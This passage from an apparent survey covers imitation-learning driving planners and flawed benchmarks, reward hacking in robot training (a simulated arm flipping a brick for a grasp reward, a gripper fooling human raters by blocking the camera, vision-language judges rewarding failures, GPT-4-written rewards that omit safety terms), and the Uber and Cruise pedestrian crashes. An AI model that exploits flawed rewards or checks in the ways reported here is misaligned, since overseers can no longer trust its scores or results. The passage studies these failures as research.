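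They then gave VAD-Base blank images. It could no longer detect anything, but its path error rose only from 0.37 m to 0.46 m. When they restored the images and set the speed input to zero, the error rose to 6.16 m. This fits causal confusion, although any planner that uses its speed would do badly with a false reading. The blank images did more harm by other measures. The collision rate, calculated on a finer grid than Zhai and colleagues used, rose from 0.33% to 0.54%.

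Because of the straight roads in nuScenes, a network that responds to the road and one that continues the car's past motion get almost the same score, so a low loss is weak evidence of which one training produced. The fixed coin in CoinRun has the same effect.

Li and colleagues added a measure of how often a planned path crosses the edge of the road. Paths from their camera-free network crossed it in 2.9% of cases, and those from the best version of UniAD in 1.6%. The measure has its own weakness, because a plan that barely moves the car gets an excellent score. Still, it revealed a side effect of UniAD's optional last step, which shifts the planned path away from other road users. This step reduced collisions from 0.62% to 0.51% but raised road-edge crossings from 1.7% to 7.8%, because it does not account for the road's edge.

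### A harder open-loop test

One defence of open-loop evaluation is that nuScenes is too easy. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) made this case in *DriveE2E*, after reconstructing 15 busy Beijing intersections in the CARLA simulator and replaying 800 traffic scenes from roadside cameras. They trained five planners, including the design by Zhai and colleagues, on half of these scenes and evaluated them in both open-loop and closed-loop tests.

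| Planner | Path error on nuScenes | Path error in DriveE2E | Successful trips in DriveE2E |
|---|---|---|---|
| No camera (Zhai and colleagues) | 0.29 m | 8.36 m | 1% |
| TCP | – | 2.56 m | 10% |
| MomAD | – | 0.98 m | 30% |
| VAD | 0.37 m | 0.89 m | 35% |
| UniAD | 1.03 m | 1.08 m | 47% |

The planner without a camera came last in both DriveE2E tests. Yu and colleagues conclude that open-loop evaluation is still informative when the scenes are complex enough, although they consider closed-loop tests essential.

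The 8.36 m figure is suspiciously high. After one second, the network's plan was already 5 m off on average. A plan that held the current velocity would be that far off only if the car accelerated or braked at about 10 m/s², which is close to the limit of a car's tyres. Difficult traffic cannot explain such a large average error in a network that receives its own velocity, so something probably went wrong in its training or its inputs. Without this planner, the evidence for the defence is weaker. Path error correctly places TCP last of the other four, but it ranks UniAD third even though UniAD had the most successful trips.

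DriveE2E's closed-loop test is also limited, because the other road users follow their recorded paths whatever the car does.

### Scoring what a plan would do

Another response is to keep the recordings but stop measuring distance from the human's path. NAVSIM, which Dauner and colleagues introduced in 2024, takes a four-second plan, simulates the car following it among the recorded traffic, and checks what happens. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, give its original score as

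$$\text{score} = N \times D \times \frac{5T + 2C + 5P}{12}$$

All five quantities run from 0 to 1. $N$ measures avoiding at-fault collisions, $D$ staying on the drivable area, $T$ keeping enough time to avoid a collision, $C$ comfort and $P$ progress. A plan that fails on $N$ or $D$ scores 0 however far it gets, while a car that stays safely parked scores 7/12, or about 0.58. NAVSIM therefore passes the crash-or-park test that most of the driving rewards in Knox and colleagues' audit fail.

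Wang and colleagues tested whether NAVSIM scores predict driving ability by collecting published results for eight planners that had also been evaluated on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test in CARLA. The rank correlation between the two was 0.90. For plain path error and closed-loop results, they report a correlation of −0.36 across seven planners, although the values they print for those planners give −0.14. The ideal value is −1, because a lower error is better, so either figure is too weak to be useful.

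The correlation of 0.90 comes from only eight planners, and a standard approximation puts its 95% confidence interval at roughly 0.5 to 0.98. Among the five planners with the highest NAVSIM scores, the correlation is only 0.6, so NAVSIM is better at separating weak planners from strong ones than at ranking the strong ones.

The correlation is also measured against Bench2Drive's driving score, which, like the score used to test CaRL, can be higher for a car that crashes than for one that stays parked. A car that hits another vehicle and then finishes its route can score 60 out of 100. This may partly explain why NAVSIM's progress term predicted the driving score well (a correlation of 0.83) and its collision term did not (0.45). Another reason, according to Wang and colleagues, is that the eight planners hardly differ on the collision term, all scoring between 97.8 and 99.5 out of 100.

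A planner called SafeDrive scored best on all three of NAVSIM's safety terms but fell from third place on NAVSIM to fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to Bench2Drive's penalties for slow driving and suggest adding one to NAVSIM. That explanation is doubtful, because they say the Bench2Drive protocol used for these results measures slow driving separately from the driving score. A slow-driving penalty might make the two benchmarks agree more closely, but it would also lower NAVSIM scores for cautious driving.

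### A blind planner that outscored the human

A benchmark's software can affect its scores as much as its formula does. NAVSIM's second version does not penalize a planner for breaking a rule if the human driver broke it in the same scene, such as by crossing a lane marking to get around a parked van. Wei, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation*, found a setup in which this sensible exception disabled most of the safety checks.

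Before scoring a path, NAVSIM converts it into speeds and steering and simulates the result. With one documented set of software libraries, the conversion produced impossible speeds, and the simulated car ended up kilometres from the road. The same error made the human driver appear to leave the road too, so NAVSIM did not penalise the planner for leaving the road.

To expose the fault, the team used a planner that drives straight ahead and receives no information about other road users. It scored 79.6 out of 100 across 12,146 test scenes, while the human drivers' paths scored 74.0. When the team bypassed the faulty conversion, the planner's score fell to 13.3 and the humans' rose to 88.9. Using different library versions also removed the fault.

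The audit covers one scoring mode and one software setup. Wei and colleagues cannot tell how many published scores the fault affected, because papers rarely list their numerical libraries. They recommend testing a blind planner before trusting any ranking. This test takes little effort and would also have exposed the problem with nuScenes.

### Ninety degrees at a junction

Even a correctly calculated NAVSIM score covers only plans that start at or near places the human driver reached. Gao and colleagues tested how planners do when they have to keep driving, using 269 ordinary turns in three photorealistic simulators of real streets. On NAVSIM's turns, four leading planners planned successfully 86–95% of the time. In the simulators, the same four drove through 9–68% of turns successfully, depending on the planner and the simulator, even though the pass rule was more lenient. Replays of the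 human drives passed 88–100% of the time.

Only about a tenth of the failures were collisions with other vehicles. In most of the rest, the car left the road, hit something beside it, stalled or missed the turn. The planners did best on the simulator that their developers had trained them on or reported results for, passing 64% of turns there on average and 36% elsewhere.

Two experiments link the failures to compounding error. Gao and colleagues rotated the car by 4° at the entrance to the junction on turns that three planners normally passed. Each planner failed between a fifth and a third of these turns when the car was rotated in the direction that caused it trouble. Moving the car 5 cm sideways caused one failure in 176 attempts. On 71 failed turns, they then rotated each plan to cancel the car's heading error, usually by less than 2°. This rescued 36 turns, while rotations of the same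 size in a random direction rescued three. A real car could not use this correction, because it requires the human's path.

More dangerous situations are even harder for learned planners. Gao and colleagues cite tests in simulated encounters with stopped, oncoming and crossing vehicles, where UniAD crashed in 89% of runs and VAD in 93%.

### Training on mistakes

Human recordings contain few mistakes, so engineers can add some. Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale of Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, did this in *ChauffeurNet* (2018) after finding that plain imitation was not enough even with 30 million examples. They took recorded paths, pushed the car off course partway along and drew a smooth path back. They also added losses for overlapping with other road users and for leaving the road. The two changes depend on each other because some of the altered paths end in collisions, which gives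 the collision loss examples that the original recordings lack.

ChauffeurNet's training hid the car's past motion in half the examples to discourage the network from simply continuing it. In simulation, the network trained by plain imitation got stuck behind a parked car and could not recover after being pushed off course on a bend. The full ChauffeurNet model handled both situations and also drove a real car.

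An alternative is to let the network drive, mistakes included, and train it on the right action for each situation it reaches, as supplied by a teacher. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced this method, called DAgger, in 2011. Gao and colleagues applied it to openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system designed to keep its lane and not to turn at junctions. Ordinary imitation raised its success rate on turns in one of three simulators from 19% to 51%, and a further stage with DAgger raised it to 76%. That stage also added hand-written speed rules, but removing them did not measurably change the success rate on turns, although it lowered the overall driving score. Leaving out the examples from the network's own driving lowered the success rate by 9 to 15 percentage points across the three simulators.

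The openpilot network was then trained on staged mistakes similar to ChauffeurNet's. It recovered from 23 of 27 pushes, compared with 14 for a network that had trained equally long without the staged mistakes. But it passed no more ordinary turns in any of the simulators, and in one its pass rate was 17 percentage points lower. This suggests that practice at recovering from artificial pushes may not carry over to the errors a network makes by itself. It doesn't contradict the ChauffeurNet result, because the openpilot network, unlike ChauffeurNet, had already learned from its own mistakes.

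### Reinforcement learning on top of imitation

A third remedy combines the imitation loss with a reward. Lu, Fu and colleagues at Waymo tested this in *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), using more than 100,000 miles of recorded city driving. Their reward only penalizes collisions and leaving the road. A car could maximize that reward by staying parked, so the network has to learn to make progress by imitating human drivers. This design avoids the main fault in the driving rewards that Knox and colleagues audited, where the reward for progress outweighs the penalty for a crash.

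Imitation alone did well in easy scenes that the recordings covered thoroughly. The combined method reduced failures by more than 38% in the most difficult scenes, though up to 62% of the failures remained. Adding a penalty therefore helped most where human examples were scarce.

Guan and colleagues also see reinforcement learning as a supplement to imitation in most current research, although a few planners, such as CaRL, train without human examples. Having a camera-based network drive millions of times in a realistic simulator takes a lot of computation. According to Gao and colleagues, most training after imitation therefore still uses recorded situations, and some of it uses rule-based path scores as the reward.

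Using a benchmark's score as the training reward makes the benchmark's faults more serious, because training then searches for plans that score well under them. A network trained on the faulty NAVSIM setup, for example, would lose almost no reward for leaving the road. Even a correct score would not solve compounding error as long as every plan starts from a recorded position. AutoVLA, a planner trained with reinforcement learning on such scores, gets 89.5 out of 100 on NAVSIM, but it passed 19%, 13% and 42% of the turns in the three simulators.

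## Robots whose rewards were written or learned by other models

A driving benchmark's score can also serve as a training reward, but most tasks for robot arms and legs have no such score, so researchers write a reward for each task or train a model to supply one. Two simulated grasping experiments from 2017 show how each approach can go wrong.

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. The arm learned nothing from a reward for stacking alone, because random movements hardly ever stack two bricks. The team added smaller rewards for reaching the brick and for grasping it. They counted the brick as grasped when it was at least 3 cm above the table, assuming that only an arm holding the brick could get it there. In one draft of this reward, they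 used the wrong reference point on the brick, and the arm earned the grasping reward by flipping the brick. People retelling this example often say that the reward measured the height of the brick's bottom face. That would explain the flip, but Popov and colleagues mention only a wrong reference point.

With another draft of the reward function, the arm never stacked the brick, because doing so meant losing the grasping reward before earning the stacking reward. The finished policies succeeded from 95.5% of 1,000 random starting positions.

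OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes how to train a robot without writing a reward by hand. A person watches two short clips of the robot and picks the one that looks closer to the goal. A model learns a reward that best explains these choices, and the robot is trained on that reward with reinforcement learning. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which took a person less than an hour to make. But a robot that was supposed to grasp objects learned to place its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping. The learned reward matched the person's judgement, but the person could not see depth in the clips. OpenAI fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth.

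Such stories mostly circulate informally. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 from across machine learning and argues that large models trained on internet data have not removed these faults and can make them worse. The collection can't show how often such surprises happen, but it is relevant to robotics because researchers now use large models to write rewards and to judge success.

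### Sixteen drafts at a time

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) uses GPT-4, a large language model, to write rewards. The system gives GPT-4 a short description of the task and the simulator code that defines what the robot can observe and do. GPT-4 then writes 16 candidate rewards as Python programs. Eureka uses PPO to train a policy on each program that runs, and scores the policies with a task metric from the benchmark, such as whether the robot completed the task.

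Eureka then returns the best reward to GPT-4, along with the task metric and the value of each reward term at regular intervals during training. GPT-4 can use these values to identify which terms the policy failed to improve. GPT-4 writes 16 revisions, and the cycle repeats for five rounds. Eureka runs five separate searches per task, so it can try 400 rewards.

*DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) shows one round of GPT-4's revisions to the reward function for a four-legged robot learning to balance on a ball. GPT-4 made the penalty for jerky actions five times larger and replaced a fixed bonus for staying high enough with one that grew with height. The average task score over training rose from about 116 to 408.

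GPT-4's rewards matched or beat the task designers' own rewards on 24 of 29 simulated tasks (83%). The average normalised improvement across the 29 tasks was 52%. The training settings favoured the human rewards because researchers had tuned the settings for them, but Eureka chose its rewards using the same metric that decided the comparison. When Ma and colleagues withheld the statistics on individual reward terms, the average normalised score on nine of the tasks fell by 28.6%.

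Most of GPT-4's rewards correlated only weakly with the human-written ones, and a few that correlated negatively performed much better than the human-written rewards. Poor agreement with an expert's reward is therefore weak evidence that a new reward is bad.

Eureka automates the trial and error that led human experts to overfit their rewards to one training setup. Like those experts, it tunes each reward on one algorithm with fixed settings. It also needs someone to supply the task metric, which Ma and colleagues acknowledge may not fully match what people want. They tested an alternative on a simulated humanoid learning to run, in which a person described what was wrong with each gait and GPT-4 revised the reward accordingly. The resulting robot ran slightly slower than the one trained on Eureka's best reward for the metric, but a large majority of 20 people who compared videos preferred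 it. Its gait was also safer and more stable, as the person had asked.

### A gait that worked only in simulation

DrEureka adapts this loop to train policies in simulation and run them on real hardware. Its main test used the Unitree Go1, a small four-legged robot with 12 joints, which had to run forward at 2 metres per second. The task metric adds up $\exp(-(v-2)^2/0.25)$ over the run, where $v$ is the forward speed, so it measures only forward speed.

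Ma and colleagues compared two prompts for GPT-4. In the first, they asked only for a reward that would make the robot run at exactly 2 metres per second. In the second, they added a safety instruction, telling GPT-4 that the policy would run on a real robot and asking for steady movement, smooth commands, a level torso about 0.34 m above the ground, and legs that stay within their joint limits.

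| Prompt | Speed in simulation | Speed on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| With safety instruction | 1.70 m/s | 1.21 m/s |
| Without safety instruction | 1.83 m/s | 0 m/s |

Without the safety instruction, the simulated robot ran with its hip and three of its feet dragging on the ground, and the real robot fell on its face at the starting line. The task metric would not have revealed this failure. It gives 0.89 points per step at a steady 1.83 metres per second and 0.70 at 1.70, so the gait that failed in reality scores about 28% higher.

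The reward that GPT-4 wrote with the safety instruction multiplies five factors together. In one formula, it is

$$r = L\,\exp\bigl(-|v-2| - 5\,|h-0.34| - 5g - 0.1a\bigr)$$

Here $h$ is the height of the torso in metres, $g$ measures how far the torso tilts, and $a$ is the size of the change in commands since the previous step. $L$ is 0 if any joint is beyond its limit and 1 otherwise, so running faster can't make up for a joint beyond its limit on that step. The other terms still trade off against one another, because multiplying exponentials adds their exponents. Letting the torso sag by 10 cm multiplies the reward by 0.61, and so does running half a metre per second too slowly.

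### Limits that the reward has to state

A simulated robot can strain its motors without damaging them. Ma and colleagues point out that it can often score higher by doing so, which leads a search that selects rewards by simulated score to favour those without safety terms. A designer who wants the policy to spare the motors therefore has to penalize strain in the reward. The human-written reward for the same robot includes penalties for several physical limits, but GPT-4's rewards include fewer such penalties.

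| Term in the reward | GPT-4, no safety instruction | GPT-4, safety instruction | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden changes in commands | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Torso height | No | Yes | Yes |
| Torso tilt | No | Yes | Yes |
| Joint limits | No | Yes | Yes |
| Motor torque (turning force) | No | No | Yes |
| Collisions | No | No | Yes |

When given the safety instruction, GPT-4 wrote a reward term for each item the prompt named and no others, so much of the safety knowledge in this reward came from the engineers who wrote the prompt. Even without the instruction, GPT-4 penalised sudden changes in commands and fast rotation of the body, but these penalties did not prevent the dragging gait.

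The human-written reward deducts 0.02 points for each step with a collision, equal to the most the robot can earn on that step for matching the target forward speed. GPT-4's reward has no term for contact and discourages a dragging hip only through the torso's height.

The missing torque term may also have mattered. DrEureka prepares policies for real conditions with domain randomization, which varies friction, mass and other physical properties at random during simulated training. GPT-4 chooses the ranges, within limits that the system finds by testing how far each property can change before an initial policy fails. Ma and colleagues ran two experiments without these limits, but kept the reward generated with the safety instruction in the prompt. In each experiment, 15 of the 16 policies still moved jerkily and dangerously on the real robot, and many immediately triggered the protection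 that cuts power to the motors.

### Sixteen policies on real hardware

With the full method, Ma and colleagues trained policies on 16 sets of ranges and tested them on a 5 m track. The best set averaged 1.83 metres per second and always finished. The average across all 16 was 1.66, compared with 1.32 for the human-designed reward and ranges. The average is the fairer comparison, because the team found the best set by testing on the real robot. The human design was also used for a harder task, training one policy to run at many speeds.

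Results were more mixed on a second task, turning a cube in a robot hand for 20 seconds. DrEureka's best policy turned the cube 9.39 radians, about one and a half revolutions, compared with 3.24 radians for the human-designed policy. On average, DrEureka's policies turned the cube 4.67 radians but held it for only 16.3 seconds, whereas the human-designed policy never dropped it. An engineer who could not test all 16 policies might have picked one that drops the cube. Ma and colleagues list as a limitation that they have no way to select policies before deployment.

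DrEureka also trained the Go1 to walk on a yoga ball, a task with no existing human-written reward. The simulator could model only a rigid ball, but the real robot stayed on a soft one for an average of 15.4 seconds in the laboratory. In these tests, a person held a loose horizontal leash that kept the robot in a small area without supporting its weight. Outdoors, with its speed limited, the robot once stayed on the ball for more than four minutes.

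### Judges that watch a recording

A simulator can calculate a task metric from the exact position of every object, but a real robot usually has only camera images. One experiment can also produce hundreds or thousands of attempts to review. Researchers increasingly review them with a vision-language model, a network that takes images and text as input and outputs text. They give the model the instruction and a recording of the attempt, and use its output as the reward.

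*RoboReward* (2026) gives examples of Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model designed for robotics, misjudging attempts by real robots. The model gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt that ended with a toy monkey held above a towel and not clearly placed on it, but only 2 out of 5 to one in which the robot pulled a drawer open. Scoring a failure as a success rewards the wrong behaviour, so training makes it more common. Missed successes weaken the learning signal because the robot doesn't receive rewards it earned.

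*FailBench* (2026) tests these judges on 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 public sources. Twelve sources contain recordings of real robots, and the other two contain simulated runs of policies built for real robots. Models trained specifically to detect robot failures scored below every general-purpose model except the smallest. Five of them could be compared directly with the models they were trained from, and all five had become worse at recognising failures from sources outside their training.

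The benchmark measures balanced accuracy, which averages the share of successes that a judge accepts and the share of failures that it rejects. A judge with high balanced accuracy can still give a poor reward signal. Suppose a robot early in training succeeds in 5 of 100 attempts, and the judge accepts all five but also accepts 10% of the failures. Its balanced accuracy is 95%, yet it rewards about 9.5 failures along with the five successes, so nearly two-thirds of the rewards go to failures.

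Making the judge stricter can reduce the number of failures it counts as successes. *VLAW* (2026) describes a judge based on a small vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-4B, which takes 16 frames from each recording. When prompted for a plain yes or no, it accepted too many failures. Counting an attempt as successful only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8 greatly reduced these errors. But with the plain question, the judge had already missed 7 of 22 real successes, and a stricter threshold on the same model cannot recover those and may lose more.

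A model that judges robot performance can do much worse when a robot is trained on its rewards than when it is tested on recorded attempts. In an assembly experiment in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), the reward predicted by a vision-language model rose during training, but the robot never completed the task. *SOLE-R1* (2026), which uses a video-language model as the only reward for robot learning, finds that general-purpose judges such as GPT-5 and Gemini fail mainly in this way. Its own specialised model more often failed by giving rewards too flat or noisy to learn from. This failure is safer because the robot learns little but does not learn to get high rewards without doing the task.

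All the models in that comparison missed brief events, misread partly visible objects, and gave credit when an object was merely close to its target or lined up with it. The robot that placed its gripper in front of the camera in 2017 exploited the same weakness with partial views.

### When a low error guarantees a good policy

A judge's error rate depends on the attempts it is tested on. Suppose 1% of recorded attempts fail with a toy hovering above the towel, and a judge accepts all of these but is right about everything else. Its accuracy on these recordings is 99%, but a policy that always leaves the toy hovering would earn the full reward without ever succeeding.

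In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) compare a learned reward's average error on its training data with the regret of a policy trained on that reward, which is how far the policy's true return falls short of the best possible. They prove that a sufficiently low error guarantees low regret, but that for any fixed error above zero, some realistic datasets still allow high regret.

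The second result follows from a simple construction. Let the true reward $R$ lie between 0 and 1, and let $D(s,a)$ be the share of the data in which the robot takes action $a$ in situation $s$. The average error of the learned reward $\hat{R}$ is

$$\varepsilon = \sum_{s,a} D(s,a)\,\bigl|\hat{R}(s,a) - R(s,a)\bigr|$$

A bad policy may produce situation-action pairs that make up at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the data. If the learned reward is 1, the maximum, on those pairs and equals the true reward everywhere else, its average error is at most $\varepsilon$, but no policy can earn more learned reward than the bad one.

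This resembles the earlier theorem about rare training situations that separate two goals, but here training can make those situations common, because the robot seeks out situations where the learned reward is high, including ones where hardly anyone has checked it.

The guarantee requires data on everything the robot could do. If every combination of situation and action makes up at least a share $d$ of the data, the learned reward cannot be wrong by more than $\varepsilon/d$ anywhere. With discount factor $\gamma$, the return of any policy is then wrong by at most $\varepsilon/(d(1-\gamma))$. Training may overrate the policy it chooses by that amount and underrate the best one by as much, so a simple form of the guarantee is

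$$\text{regret} \le \frac{2\varepsilon}{d\,(1-\gamma)}$$

This assumes that training finds the best policy under the learned reward. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the highest possible return is 100, and keeping regret below 10 requires an average error below $0.05d$. If the data cover 10,000 combinations evenly, the error must be below 0.000005. A robot with 12 joints, each in one of ten positions, has a trillion possible postures. Camera images add many more situations, so no test of a real robot's reward could establish that its error is small enough.

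The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that an ordinary learned reward will fail this way, but the assembly experiment shows that one can. Fluri and colleagues also prove that similar problems remain when training penalises a policy for straying from a reference policy, although such a penalty did help in the traffic-merging experiments.

Another remedy is to keep checking the reward as the robot's behaviour changes. The 2017 method did this by asking people to compare new clips throughout training, especially where the reward model's predictions were least certain. If the new labels are right, they can correct the learned reward in the situations the robot now reaches. They did not help with the gripper in front of the camera, because the person judging the new clips had the same view.

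## Two self-driving crashes in situations the designers had not specified

Researchers working in a simulator or laboratory can inspect the reward, find the fault and retrain the system. After a crash on a public road, investigators can often establish what a car's software did to within a tenth of a second, but they seldom learn what loss its engineers trained it on. Two crashes with unusually detailed public records happened in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 and in San Francisco in 2023. In each, a self-driving car hit a pedestrian in circumstances its software handled badly, and investigators found no broken component in either car.

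### Detected for 5.6 seconds

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The vehicle was a Volvo SUV that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with an experimental driving system. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the system's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

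The SUV was heading north in the right-hand lane at about 44 mph (71 km/h). The woman was crossing from its left, away from any crosswalk, on a dry road with street lighting.

The system classified each object it detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from the usual goal of that class and the object's earlier tracked positions. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would normally get the goal of following the lane. An "other" object got no goal, and the system treated it as static. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk got no explicit goal either, although the system might still predict a crossing from a person's speed if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. Whenever an object's classification changed, the system stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path.

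| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Along the left lane, or static |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the SUV's lane |
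| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane, directly ahead |

A single position doesn't show which way an object is moving, so after most changes of classification the system treated the woman as stationary again. When a classification lasted long enough for a new prediction, the system forecast that she would travel up the road with the traffic. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it treated her as static and planned to steer around her on the right, the direction in which she was walking.

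The system had first detected her when she was about 107 metres away. A car travelling at 44 mph can stop in that distance by braking at about 1.8 m/s², roughly a quarter of the hardest braking the system allowed.

### A one-second wait

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the system could no longer steer around her and detected an emergency. Uber defined an emergency as a situation where preventing a collision would take braking harder than 7 m/s², or a change in braking faster than 5 m/s³. The system then suppressed braking for one second, or until the human operator took over, while it checked the hazard and calculated another path. Uber told the NTSB that it had added this delay to keep false alarms from causing extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres. The system did not alert the operator when the delay began.

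After the wait, the system braked as hard as its limits allowed, but only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

Together, these rules left few situations in which the car would brake hard. A real hazard that the car cannot avoid within its braking limits becomes even harder to avoid after the car drives towards it for another second. The car could brake hard after the wait only if the hazard had moved or the system had revised its estimate.

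In Tempe, the wait ended and the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator turned the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, and the SUV hit the woman at about 39 mph.

Based on the recorded speeds, the SUV was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the wait began. This distance allows a rough estimate of what immediate braking would have achieved, assuming the brakes had no lag.

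| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Approximate impact speed |
|---|---|
| None beyond the recorded slowing | 39 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², with jerk limited to 5 m/s³ | 35 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², with jerk limited to 20 m/s³ | 23 mph |
| The 0.92 g that police judged possible on that road | Stops just short |

Removing the wait alone would therefore have made little difference in this crash, because with the jerk limit of 5 m/s³ the SUV needed 1.4 seconds to reach full braking, more than it had left before impact. The third row uses the jerk limit that Uber adopted after the crash. The last row leaves a margin of less than two metres, which a real lag in the brakes could easily use up.

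### When to brake for a doubtful hazard

Uber's concern about false alarms involves a real trade-off. Let $p$ be the probability that a detected hazard is real, $C_f$ the cost of braking for a false alarm, and $C_m$ the cost of failing to brake for a real hazard. Braking has an average cost of $(1-p)C_f$, and not braking has an average cost of $pC_m$. Braking is therefore better when

$$p > \frac{C_f}{C_f + C_m}$$

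The right side is the probability at which the two choices cost the same, much like the indifference point for driving and staying parked.

If the loss for a missed hazard is 10 times the loss for a false stop, the car should brake when the probability of a real hazard is above 1/11, or about 9%. If the loss is 1,000 times as large, the threshold falls to 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. When one alarm in 200 (0.5%) is real, a car using the first ratio should ignore a typical alarm, and a car using the second should brake.

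The right ratio depends on whether anyone else will prevent the crash. If a missed hazard would carry a loss of 1,000 on its own but an attentive operator catches 99 out of 100, the average loss falls to 10 and the threshold rises from 0.1% to 9%. A rule that suppresses braking can therefore be reasonable with a reliable operator but dangerous without one. The operator in Tempe looked down towards the centre console for 34% of the time that the SUV was moving on public roads. Even if she had caught every hazard during the rest of the trip, the average loss from a missed hazard would still have been 340, and the threshold about 0.3%.

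False stops also carry risks. Cruise's 2024 *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* warns that unexpected braking by the company's self-driving cars may increase the risk of a rear-end collision. Uber's test vehicles had been involved in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while in autonomous mode. In 25 of these, another vehicle rear-ended the test vehicle, although the NTSB does not attribute those crashes to false alarms.

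However, the cost of a false stop would have to be very large to justify ignoring a small chance of killing someone. The US government values a statistical life at $11.6 million, so ignoring a 0.5% chance of a death that braking would prevent makes sense only if a false stop costs more than about $58,000.

The NTSB does not give the system's false-alarm rate, so its report does not show whether a typical alarm was above or below a sensible threshold. The formula does count against the rule for unavoidable collisions, because when the system is certain that a collision is coming, $p$ is 1, and braking is better whenever it reduces the harm at all. Slowing gradually could be justified by doubt about the hazard, but not by the fact that braking would come too late to prevent the crash.

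### The operator and the company

The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down 6 seconds before impact and looked back at the road about 1 second before it. The NTSB identified her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

It also blamed Uber's inadequate safety culture. The self-driving group had no safety division, no manager responsible solely for the risks of testing, and no formal safety plan. In autumn 2017, it had cut each vehicle's crew from two people to one. Managers seldom checked the video from inside the vehicles, even though reviews over the previous year had caught 18 operators breaking the company's phone policy. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings.

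The NTSB said that Arizona's weak oversight of testing also contributed to the crash, as did the drug-impaired pedestrian's decision to cross where she did.

Uber had also set the Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes could not prioritise between competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its braking system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so these results are probably optimistic.

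After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and to include crossing outside a crosswalk among a pedestrian's possible goals. Uber also removed the one-second wait, allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash, and kept Volvo's emergency braking active. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a later version of the software began braking more than 4 seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after removing the wait, but by then it was testing only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph and with two people in each vehicle.

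### A pedestrian thrown into the next lane

On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her along the road. Cruise (2024) released a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel with a redacted technical analysis by Exponent, an engineering consultancy. Koopman (2024) combined the timelines from both documents and drew safety lessons from them in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*.

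The taxi and a human-driven Nissan had set off side by side from a red light. The woman stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against the signal, 7.9 seconds before the taxi hit her. The taxi's software predicted that she would cross its lane, and the taxi kept accelerating, from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph, until she had crossed it. Koopman considers this inconsistent with a California law that requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down or take other action necessary for the pedestrian's safety.

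She then stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The taxi's predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them. According to Exponent, the software checked whether either path would conflict with the taxi's own, but not whether she and the Nissan might collide.

The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph, and its driver later fled. She landed in the taxi's lane 0.78 seconds before the taxi hit her, when it was about 6.5 metres from the point of impact. The taxi would have narrowly avoided her if it had braked the moment she landed, but its braking command came about half a second later. It hit her at 18.6 mph, and its left front wheel ran over her.

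Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided this impact either. A driver typically takes 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to react even to an expected hazard. But Exponent also found that an alert driver would have known the car had hit something and would have investigated before driving on.

### A fallback that moved the car

The taxi stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. About 0.05 seconds later, it began to pull over with the woman underneath.

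A self-driving car performs a fallback manoeuvre when it should not continue its trip. The manoeuvre has its own objective, usually to reach a "minimal risk condition". The industry's standard definition of this condition is a stable, stopped state intended to reduce the risk of a crash. Koopman points out that, despite the name, this doesn't guarantee the lowest possible risk.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that after a collision the taxi could pull over or stay where it was, depending on the other road users involved, the location of the impact and its apparent severity. Pulling over is sensible after a minor sideswipe because a car stopped in a traffic lane may cause another crash or block an ambulance. Cruise had particular reason to avoid this, since its cars had already angered city officials by obstructing traffic and emergency crews.

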